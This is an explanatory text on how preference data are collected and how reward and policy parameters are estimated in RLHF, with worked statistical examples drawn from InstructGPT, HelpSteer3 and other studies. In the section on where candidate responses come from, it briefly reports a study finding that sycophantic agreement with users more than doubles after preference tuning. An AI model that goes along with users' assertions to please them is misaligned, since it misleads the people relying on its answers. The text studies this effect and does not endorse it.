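# How preference data are generated and how reward and policy parameters are estimated in RLHF

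## The RLHF pipeline as a statistical procedure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators read two or more responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these records to score any response, and further training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Developers use the method for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as whether an explanation is helpful or whether a summary leaves out the right things.

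Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, translate RLHF's vocabulary into statistical terms: a prompt is a covariate, a response is a draw from a conditional distribution, a preference label is the outcome of a paired comparison, and the reward is a latent score behind that outcome. Paired-comparison models are old and usually rank a fixed set of items, such as chess players. In RLHF, the items are newly generated texts, often from the developer's own model, and the developer then uses the estimated scores to change what that model generates. This loop causes a good part of the statistical difficulty.

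### From pretrained model to tuned policy

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If the model gives "Blue" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of a reply and "light" 0.4 as the next, the reply begins "Blue light" with probability 0.2. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. This distribution is called a *policy* and written $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable weights.

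A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Supervised fine-tuning reduces this problem by raising the probability that the model assigns to good responses people have written to sample prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, the models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is then both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the fixed *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which the policy must stay close to during later training.

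Writing an ideal answer is slow, and many prompts have no single ideal answer. Comparing answers is easier. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give single responses consistent, fine-grained scores, while comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. The next stage therefore samples several responses to each prompt and asks an annotator which is better. InstructGPT's comparison set covered about 33,000 prompts. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) treat this collection as a separate stage and count four stages after pretraining, while Ouyang and colleagues include it in reward model training and count three. The longer count is more useful for a statistician because many problems arise while the data are being collected,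 before the reward model is fitted.

The *reward model* $r_\theta(x,y)$ has parameters $\theta$ of its own. Its builders usually take a language model, remove the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. The number gets its meaning from the *logistic function*,

$$\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

which turns any difference $d$ into a probability: $\sigma(0)=0.5$, $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$, $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$. If the reward model gives one response 1.4 and another 0.4, it predicts that an annotator will choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. This link between reward differences and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952.

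Fitting $\theta$ relies on the *likelihood*, the probability that the model assigns, at given parameter values, to the labels that annotators gave. If three annotators choose independently between responses A and B, and two choose A, a reward difference of $d$ in favour of A gives a likelihood of $\sigma(d)^2(1-\sigma(d))$. This is 0.125 at $d=0$, 0.144 at $d=1$ and 0.092 at $d=2$. The maximum, 0.148, is at $d\approx0.69$, where $\sigma(d)$ equals the observed share of two thirds. Training a real reward model maximises the likelihood over tens of thousands of prompts at once. One set of weights produces all the scores, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of other pairs.

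Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in the classic pipeline proximal policy optimization (PPO), nudges $\phi$ so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Then comes the next prompt. For InstructGPT this stage ran on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Unchecked, it could push the policy towards text unlike anything the annotators saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. The objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and it measures the departure by the *KL divergence*,

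$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. With only two possible responses, A and B, the reference policy might give each a probability of 0.5 and the new policy might give them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is then $0.8\log1.6+0.2\log0.4\approx0.19$.

Writing $\rho$ for the distribution that prompts come from, the policy stage maximises

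$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_\theta(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

In the toy example, suppose A has a fitted reward of 0.69, B has a reward of 0, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5. A policy that stays at 50:50 scores about 0.35. One that always answers A also scores about 0.35, because the KL penalty cancels the extra reward. The best policy answers A 80% of the time and scores about 0.46. With $\beta=1$, the best policy would answer A two thirds of the time. The developer chooses $\beta$, since the preference labels do not determine it.

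### Two estimation problems

Estimating $\theta$ is statistics in the ordinary sense. It fits an assumed probability model to a finite sample of human labels, and the estimate would differ with other annotators or prompts. Fitting $\phi$ is easy to confuse with this step because both are long training runs on similar networks.

Estimating $\phi$ uses no human labels beyond those already used to estimate $\theta$. The policy generates responses and the fitted reward model scores them, so more data can be produced as long as the budget allows. In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues on writing style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough for the reward model, while the policy trained on 2 million scored samples. More such samples reduce the noise in $\phi$ for a given reward model but add no information about what people prefer. Errors in $\theta$ carry over to $\phi$ and can grow because,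 as Liu and colleagues explain, optimisation concentrates on responses with a high predicted reward, and some of those score high only because the reward model overestimates their reward.

A one-stage alternative, best known in the form of direct preference optimization (DPO), fits $\phi$ to the preference labels without a separate reward model.

### Origins, and the place of preference rewards in 2026

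Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who trained simple simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human preferences. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When the task was to continue text in a given style, human raters preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 86% of the time. The summarisation models, trained with 60,000 labels, mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some annotators used copying as a quick check on accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation in 2020, using comparisons between two outputs and a loss that treats the difference between their rewards as the log odds that one is preferred to the other. InstructGPT followed their method in 2022 but applied it to the prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted.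 Annotators preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Liu and colleagues count InstructGPT among the landmark models of the field.

By 2026, models are trained on two other sources of signal besides learned preference rewards. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often decide whether a response is correct by comparing the final number or running the tests. Reinforcement learning on such *verifiable rewards* needs neither annotators nor a fitted reward, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. Preference labels are noisy and annotators disagree, whereas a checker's verdicts are nearly noise-free but may rarely be positive. The main statistical difficulty is then finding responses that receive any reward, rather than estimating the reward. Liu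 and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, not a replacement, because a correctness checker does not measure tone, safety or whether an explanation helped.

AI-generated labels are the other recent addition. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open pipeline that runs supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and its preference pairs come largely from AI models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of these pairs, the preferred response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the presumption that the larger model writes the better answer. For another part of the data, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from a pool of 23 open models. The same likelihood applies to these labels, but the reward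 behind them now reflects the judge's preferences or the presumption about model size. How well that reward matches any person's preferences is a separate question.

Developers' practices differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its makers dropped the conventional reward model. They use rule-based checkers where these work. Elsewhere, the policy itself evaluates responses using a rubric, and training improves both its judging and its answering. The developers' own assessment is that this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning among the texts in the training corpus.

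### Four distributions behind every label

Whoever supplies the labels, the same four things have to happen before one exists. A prompt arrives, a pair of responses to it appears, someone gets the job of judging them, and that annotator makes a choice. Let $a$ stand for the annotator and let the label $z$ be 1 if the choice falls on $y_1$ and 0 if it falls on $y_2$. The probability of the complete record is then a product:

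$$p(x,y_1,y_2,a,z)=\rho(x)\;\mu(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\nu(a\mid x,y_1,y_2)\;p(z\mid x,y_1,y_2,a).$$

For InstructGPT, $\rho$ mainly describes the prompts customers submitted through OpenAI's Playground interface, $\mu$ describes the output of mostly supervised versions of the model, and $\nu$ describes the pool of contractors. The product is just the chain rule of probability, so it requires no assumptions until it is simplified. For example, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the annotator as a random draw from a target population, with a separate distribution for prompts, so $\nu$ no longer depends on $x$.

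That simplification fails when people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon, and like such replies. The labels on jargon-heavy text then come disproportionately from people who favour it, so a reward model with no information about the annotators learns to reward jargon.

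The standard method models the last factor and takes the other three as given. The logarithm of the product is a sum of four terms, and only $\log p(z\mid x,y_1,y_2,a)$ contains $\theta$, so the rest drop out of the maximisation. The other factors still influence the data, because $\rho$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ determine which comparisons enter the likelihood and how often. If the label model were correct for every pair and every annotator, and the comparisons linked all the responses, this influence would matter only for precision, and with unlimited data any such set of comparisons would lead to the same reward differences. Neither condition holds in practice. Among the conditions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out for inferring preferences from observed labels is that every combination of prompt and responses has a nonzero probability of appearing. No collection of texts comes close to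 meeting this condition, so the reward model has to extrapolate from the comparisons that $\rho$ and $\mu$ supply.

The mix of annotators can change the fitted reward difference even for a single pair. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the usual datasets contain the prompt, the responses and the label. The usual assumption is that one stable preference probability lies behind all the labels on a pair. Suppose instead that specialists choose the detailed response A over B with probability 0.9 and lay readers with probability 0.3. In a pool with equal numbers of each, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward difference is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. With four specialists for every lay reader, A wins 78% and the difference rises to 1.27, even though each group's preferences are the same as before.

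*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) describes the common practice for choosing responses as sampling several from the initial model and picking two at random, although the choice strongly affects both the reward model and the policy. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that some responses are more likely than others to reach annotators, and that labels may be missing for reasons related to what they would have been.

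*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* finds that the rate of sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with what a user asserts, more than doubles after the DPO stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone leads to a lower rate than training on the large-versus-small pairs alone. The two sets differ in both their responses and how those responses were labelled, so either or both could explain the lower rate.

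Ziegler and colleagues come closer to varying $\mu$ by itself. They trained one summarisation policy only on comparisons of responses from the original model. For a second, they kept collecting comparisons of the policy's responses as it improved, and refitted the reward model as they went. On a dataset of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the second policy 71% of the time. The same change made no visible difference on the style tasks, where annotators split 50 to 50 on positive sentiment and 52 to 48 on vivid description.

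## Where prompts and candidate responses come from

Many RLHF methods, as Liu and colleagues note, treat prompts as independent draws from a distribution $\rho$. The usual companion assumption is that both responses are independent draws from the reference policy:

$$\mu(y_1,y_2\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x).$$

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two draws then produce the pair A–B 36% of the time, A–C 12% and B–C 6%. The other 46% of the time, the two draws are the same and there is nothing to compare. Even if C is the best response, annotators will seldom see it, and they will see it next to B less often still.

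Developers depart from both assumptions, usually for practical reasons. These departures change which comparisons are common, how much the two responses differ, and whether later data depend on what the developer learned earlier.

### The prompts behind InstructGPT

OpenAI could not start with its customers' prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely wrote instructions. Someone who wanted names for a baby boy would type the start of a numbered list and let the model carry on. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked contractors to write the first prompts, in three forms:

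- For a *plain* prompt, the contractor made up any task, with a request to keep the tasks varied.
- For a *few-shot* prompt, the contractor wrote an instruction together with several example queries and answers, such as tweets and their sentiment. From $K$ examples the team built $K$ training items, each with one example as the question and the other $K-1$ as context.
- For a *user-based* prompt, the contractor started from uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's API. A separate contractor first reduced the applications to vague task descriptions, to keep the applicants anonymous.

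OpenAI trained a first model on this material with supervised learning alone and released it in beta in early 2021. Most later prompts came from customers who tried the early models in the Playground. OpenAI notified them that it could train on what they typed. The team left out prompts from customers' own products, where informed consent was harder to get.

The team then dropped customer prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 per user ID (the appendix puts the cap at roughly 200 per organisation), and removed training prompts that contained personal information. A customer testing a template might send the same paragraph thousands of times with only a name changed. Deduplication and the cap leave few of these prompts, so $\rho$ reflects the range of tasks people bring more than the number of requests they send.

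OpenAI also kept each user's prompts in a single set when it divided the data into training, validation and test sets. If the same template had appeared in both the training and validation sets, the reward model could have done well in validation just by recognising it.

The exact numbers of prompts were:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, from contractors | 11,295 | 6,623 | 0 |
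| Training, from customers | 1,430 | 26,584 | 31,144 |
| Training, total | 12,725 | 33,207 | 31,144 |
| Validation, from contractors | 1,550 | 3,488 | 0 |
| Validation, from customers | 103 | 14,399 | 16,185 |

Contractors wrote 89% of the training prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 20% of those for the reward model and none of those for reinforcement learning. Their supervised prompts were less varied than the 89% suggests, because the few-shot method made several items out of one instruction. They were also longer than customers' prompts in the same set, averaging 437 tokens compared with 153. The single symbol $\rho$ therefore stands for three different distributions, and the reward model was trained partly on prompts unlike those on which it later scored the policy.

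Contractors sorted the reward model's prompts by use. Free generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, followed by open question answering (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%), chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%), summarisation (4.2%), classification (3.5%), questions about a supplied text (2.6%) and extracting items from a text (1.9%). The remaining 3.5% had other uses. More than 96% of the dataset was in English. There were 24 generation prompts for every extraction prompt, so the reward model had much less data for learning what makes a good extraction than what makes a good piece of writing.

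The prompts were also not independent. The reward model's training set averaged 5.35 prompts per customer, which implies about 5,000 customers. The validation set averaged 28, which implies only about 515. People tend to bring similar tasks each time, so 14,399 validation prompts from about 515 customers are a weaker check than one prompt from each of 14,399 customers.

The prompt distribution $\rho$ also depends on which model customers are using. Customers in the Playground were writing for a model that already followed instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage in evaluations. They therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results.

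### Prompts from conversations

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and chose between two candidate responses at each turn. The conversation continued from the chosen response, so each new prompt included that response and the same crowdworker's next message.

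In the helpfulness conversations, workers chose the better response, and the exchanges improved as they went on. In the harmlessness conversations, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful response, so the exchanges got worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly but thought it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Late in such a conversation, both candidates answer a prompt that already contains several harmful replies, and the data contain few examples of a model responding well from the start.

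Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) took the prompts for *HelpSteer3-Preference* from two existing logs. ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered up to April 2023, and WildChat-1M is a similar collection of about a million that runs to April 2024. The team used stratified sampling, grouping code and multilingual prompts by language and the rest by topic and complexity, then drawing from each group. The dataset has 40,476 comparisons: 18,638 general, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in languages other than English and 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. These shares reflect Nvidia's choice of what to cover and may not match the mix of prompts that any model receives in actual use.

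The prompts differ from the logs in two other ways. The team filtered out tasks with potentially unsafe prompts or responses, so the comparisons provide little information about how to handle harmful requests. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, the team also replaced its turns in longer conversations with turns from other models. As a result, a user's second message may follow an answer that the user never saw.

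### From a prompt to several responses

To produce a response, a language model computes a score $\ell_i$, the *logit*, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The *temperature* $T$ controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a token that marks the end. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at $T=1$, their probabilities at $T=0.5$ are 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and the chance that two independent draws give the same token rises from 38% to 50%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. A lower temperature usually makes responses more polished but also more alike.

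Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature $T$ of 0.7 for the style tasks and Reddit summaries and 0.5 for news summaries. They divided the model's logits by $T$ before reinforcement learning and used the resulting model as the reference policy. If a developer samples at 0.7 but computes the KL penalty from the model's original probabilities, the responses in the preference data do not come from the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ used in the penalty.

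Another way to restrict sampling is to keep only the $K$ most probable tokens at each step and rescale their probabilities. With $K=1$, the same prompt gives the same response every time. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) evaluate their models at $K=1$ but collect comparisons at $K=5$, because an annotator given two identical responses has nothing to choose between. With $K=5$, a response that contains a token ranked sixth or lower at any step will never appear in the data.

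Ziegler and colleagues also filtered responses by where they could end. For story continuations, they resampled until a full stop fell between the 16th and 24th tokens, then cut the text there. Summaries needed a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens. This made the comparison more natural for annotators, but it also meant that they saw only responses that met these requirements. During reinforcement learning, any response that did not meet them got a fixed score of −1, so the reward model did not have to score a kind of response missing from its training data.

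Running the procedure again with new random draws produces more responses to the same prompt. Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators four responses at a time, so that they read the prompt once for all four. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs share responses and an annotator, so 36 of them carry less information than 36 separate comparisons.

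### One model, several models or existing text

When both responses come from one model, many pairs barely differ. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Sixteen samples from one model included the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair mostly reflects chance or a preference for brevity, while a label on the second shows which answer the annotator thinks is right. Ziegler and colleagues likewise link disagreement among their annotators to the prominence of similar outputs in their data. Developers can deliberately select informative pairs.

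Wang and colleagues avoided such near-duplicates by giving each prompt to two different models. Their 17 models ranged from Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, to Nemotron 4, with 340 billion. Responses from different models tend to differ in several ways at once. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of many models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL gives only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that its information may be out of date and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response, but it is impossible to tell from this label alone whether the correct name, the caution or the extra length mattered. Training a reward model to distinguish these features requires many other pairs in which they vary separately.

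*DCRM* (2025), a study of how to measure the quality of response pairs, sorts preference datasets by whether the two responses share a source and whether that source is the model being trained. Data from other models are practical because anyone can reuse them for a new model. The responses can also be labelled by the size of the model that produced them, as in the Olmo 3 pipeline.

The drawback is that the dataset may not cover the kinds of responses a policy produces. None of the responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model from which Wang and colleagues built their best reward models. A policy trained from that model would respond in its own style, and whether comparisons among responses from the 17 other models apply to it would have to be tested.

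Existing public text is even further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Wang and colleagues mention two early datasets of such text: Stanford Human Preferences, from online forums, and Stack Exchange Preference, from software engineering. People wrote these responses, so $\mu$ describes what forum members chose to post. Questions that attract two serious answers are probably not typical, and a language model may give either answer a very low probability. Such data can show that readers like worked examples or dislike rudeness, but they contain little about faults peculiar to language models, such as fluent answers that cite nonexistent books.

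### Repeated rounds

Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the responses that annotators compared. Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a cycle in which developers fit the reward model, update the policy, sample new pairs from the updated policy, have people label them, and repeat. It lists Claude and the Llama series among the systems that have used this approach.

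In the three-response example, suppose the first round moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The pair B–C then rises from 6% to 26% of draws, while A–B falls from 36% to 21%. More of the labels therefore cover distinctions that the improved policy still has to get right.

How often to repeat the cycle is partly an engineering decision. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times, starting over each time on all the labels collected so far. They found this hard to run because a bug in any part stopped the whole process, and by the time they identified a careless annotator, that person's labels might already have influenced the reward model. They recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains. The example in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does this.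 It divides 75,000 prompts into three parts, begins with an existing dataset, and in each later round trains on all the data collected so far.

From the second round on, responses depend on earlier labels through the fitted reward model. The response factor becomes $\mu_t(y_1,y_2\mid x,D_{t-1})$, where $D_{t-1}$ is all the records before round $t$. Given those records, this factor still does not contain $\theta$, so the developer can pool the rounds in one likelihood, although the records are no longer independent. Later rounds can correct overrating more easily than underrating. If the first reward model overrates C, the policy produces more of C and annotators get the chance to reject it, but if the model underrates C, the policy avoids C and later rounds contain few comparisons that could correct the mistake.

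The early evidence in favour of repeated rounds is weaker than it looks. The 71% result for Reddit summaries comes from the introduction to Ziegler and colleagues' paper, but their table of human evaluations gives 64% for that comparison and 65% for news articles. In the same table, a policy trained with 60,000 labels on Reddit posts won only 40% of comparisons against one trained with 30,000. If chance differences between training runs can make the policy with more labels lose 60–40, they could also account for much of the 64–36 result in favour of repeated rounds.

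Bai and colleagues collected data on a larger scale, in three tranches. The first came from their initial models. The second used rejection sampling, in which an early preference model (their name for a reward model) picks the best of several samples to show. The third came from policies that they retrained roughly every week. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained on the fixed data. The team's preference models also rated the newer responses higher, but this is weaker evidence because the policies had been trained to score well with such models. Since more rounds also meant more data, the team ran a separate test with two datasets of equal size. One had about 44,000 comparisons from the first tranche, and the other had about 15,000 from each of the three. The team presents the result as further support for repeated collection.

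### The policy's own responses against other models' responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines preference data as *on-policy* when the response pairs come from the policy being trained or a recent checkpoint of it, and as *off-policy* otherwise. Collecting on-policy data continuously requires a judge to be available throughout training. A less demanding compromise is to sample one batch from the policy before training and mix it with existing datasets. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test how much the source of the pairs matters.

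Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison for each. In the offline version, all responses came from the starting model. In the periodic version, the team retrained after every 25,600 comparisons and sampled responses from the new policy. In the online version, the team updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. A fourth version added a measure of the reward model's uncertainty and chose the response pairs with the highest uncertainty.

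All three alternatives did much better than the offline version, and the fourth needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. This tenfold saving reflects both fresh responses and a deliberate choice of pairs, so it can't be attributed to on-policy sampling alone. The online policy updates also used the highest- and lowest-scoring samples, which the offline updates did not. The labels came from a larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than from human annotators. They followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the same reward model was used to evaluate the results. Human labels are less regular, so the saving with them might be smaller.

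*CroCo* (2026) tunes multilingual models on preferences among their own outputs. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings after training on its own responses. When the researchers repeated the pipeline with responses from aya-3B and changed nothing else, the gains reached at most 1.7 points and were often nil or slightly negative. *CroCo* concludes that the origin of the responses matters here, not their quality. The aya-3B responses were usable, since aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on them. But aya-3B is a much smaller model than EuroLLM-9B, and responses good enough to improve the smaller model may do little for the larger one. Repeating the test with a stronger model's responses would better separate the effect of origin from that of quality.

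Stronger responses sometimes produce better results than the model's own. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds of DPO. In each round they used either the model's own responses or those in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from other models. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds. The scores are win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, corrected for length. Two of the Zephyr figures are approximate because they were calculated from reported gains.

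| Responses used in training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Others' | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Others', then others' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Others', then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then others' | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models' responses in the first round, and its own responses still worked better in the second. Zephyr started with a much lower score and at first improved more with other models' responses. After that round, training on its own responses added 12.5 points, while a second round of training on UltraFeedback added only 3. Phi-2 barely changed in any condition, and training only on its own responses made it slightly worse.

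Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. Early on, a model needs diverse responses to learn what the judge values, and later it needs high-quality responses close to what it can already produce. The three-response example is consistent with this explanation. A weak policy gives good responses so little probability that pairs of its own samples rarely include one, and labeling more of those pairs will not show what a good response looks like. Other models can supply the missing responses. Once the policy produces good responses itself, comparisons among its own samples cover the responses it is likely to give.

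Three models that differ in size, family and previous training are weak evidence for a general rule, and Phi-2's changes are too small to add much, although Sun and colleagues also report supporting experiments on Qwen 2.5 and Pythia. The Zephyr result is stronger evidence because the data that worked better changed after one round of training, while the model, judge and benchmark were the same.

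## How annotators' judgements become preference labels

An annotator reads two or more responses to a prompt, decides which is better and enters an answer. The developer then converts that answer into a form the likelihood can use, normally the triple $(x,y_w,y_l)$ of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. These steps leave out most of what the annotator noticed and entered, and some of the omissions change what the reward model learns.

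### Screening and instructions

Ouyang and colleagues used a test to choose the contractors for InstructGPT. They flagged sensitive texts and ranked responses themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them on both tasks. Candidates also answered delicate prompts, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement and a score of 6, but used their judgement to make the final choice. The selection process therefore favoured people who already tended to agree with OpenAI's researchers.

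Contractors worked from written instructions and could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room. The instructions changed during the project. Contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asked for risky advice, for example, a contractor labelling training data would lean towards a response that gave it over one that declined, but might reject the same response in the final evaluation. OpenAI also dropped a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful", because answering it took too much guesswork about how someone would use the text, and replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response denigrates a protected class.

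Wang and colleagues used a much larger pool of annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, with more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science prompts and software engineering work experience for code. They could search the web but not consult a language model. The guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, with length or complexity used only to break ties.

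### What the annotator enters and what the developer keeps

InstructGPT's contractors first rated each response separately, scoring its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the responses to the prompt from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and contractors could skip a prompt if they could not tell what the user wanted. Some unclear prompts still remained, since contractors marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous.

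Suppose a contractor gives responses A to E scores of 6, 6, 4, 3 and 1 and ranks them in that order, with A and B tied. The five responses make ten pairs, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties, so nine triples remain. "A over E" and "C over D" count equally, although the scores differ by five points in the first pair and one point in the second. The triples don't include the reason for a ranking, such as E giving harmful advice, or the contractor's identity, which a model of differing annotators would need.

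Triples that come from the same ranking cannot contradict one another. An annotator who judged the pairs separately might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but a ranking cannot contain such a cycle. The data can therefore look more consistent than the annotator's judgements are.

Dropping ties can exaggerate the difference between two responses. For example, ten annotators might compare responses A and B, with three choosing A, one choosing B and six calling it a tie. Without the ties, A wins three comparisons out of four and the fitted reward difference is $\log 3\approx1.10$. If each tie counts as half a vote for each response, A wins 60% and the difference is 0.41.

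Other answer formats lose different information. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, by Lambert, compares a five-point scale that allows ties, used by the public evaluation site LMArena, with the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint and forces a choice. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, so it does not produce a pair. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs of one preferred and one rejected response, whatever the annotators entered.

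HelpSteer3-Preference filtered and averaged its annotators' judgements before that reduction. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, and wrote a short reason. They could also answer that neither response was valid, and a single such answer removed the pair from the dataset. Wang and colleagues then kept the three scores closest to each other, discarded the pair if even these were more than 2 points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. They published the pairs whose rounded average was 0 but did not use them to train reward models.

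If five annotators enter 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the rule keeps 2, 2 and 1 and gives a result of 2. Response 2 becomes $y_w$, although two of the five preferred response 1 and one of them thought it much better. If three annotators enter 1, 1 and −1, the average of 0.33 rounds to 0 and the pair is excluded from training, although two of the three preferred response 2.

There is still a case for ignoring the strength of a preference. Scores cluster around −2 and 2 in the general, science and code data, but around 0 in the multilingual data, whose annotators came from a different vendor. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people to use the scale differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If the vendors' training is the reason, a score of 2 means different things in the two pools, and it is safer to keep only the direction of the preference.

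### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. A separate group, whose labels OpenAI did not use in training, agreed on 77.3 ± 1.3%, even though its members had not taken the screening test. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) cite 63% agreement for Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data.

Two people who toss coins also agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

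$$\text{kappa}=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With chance agreement at 50%, the 72.6% for InstructGPT corresponds to a kappa of 0.45, and Anthropic's 63% to 0.26.

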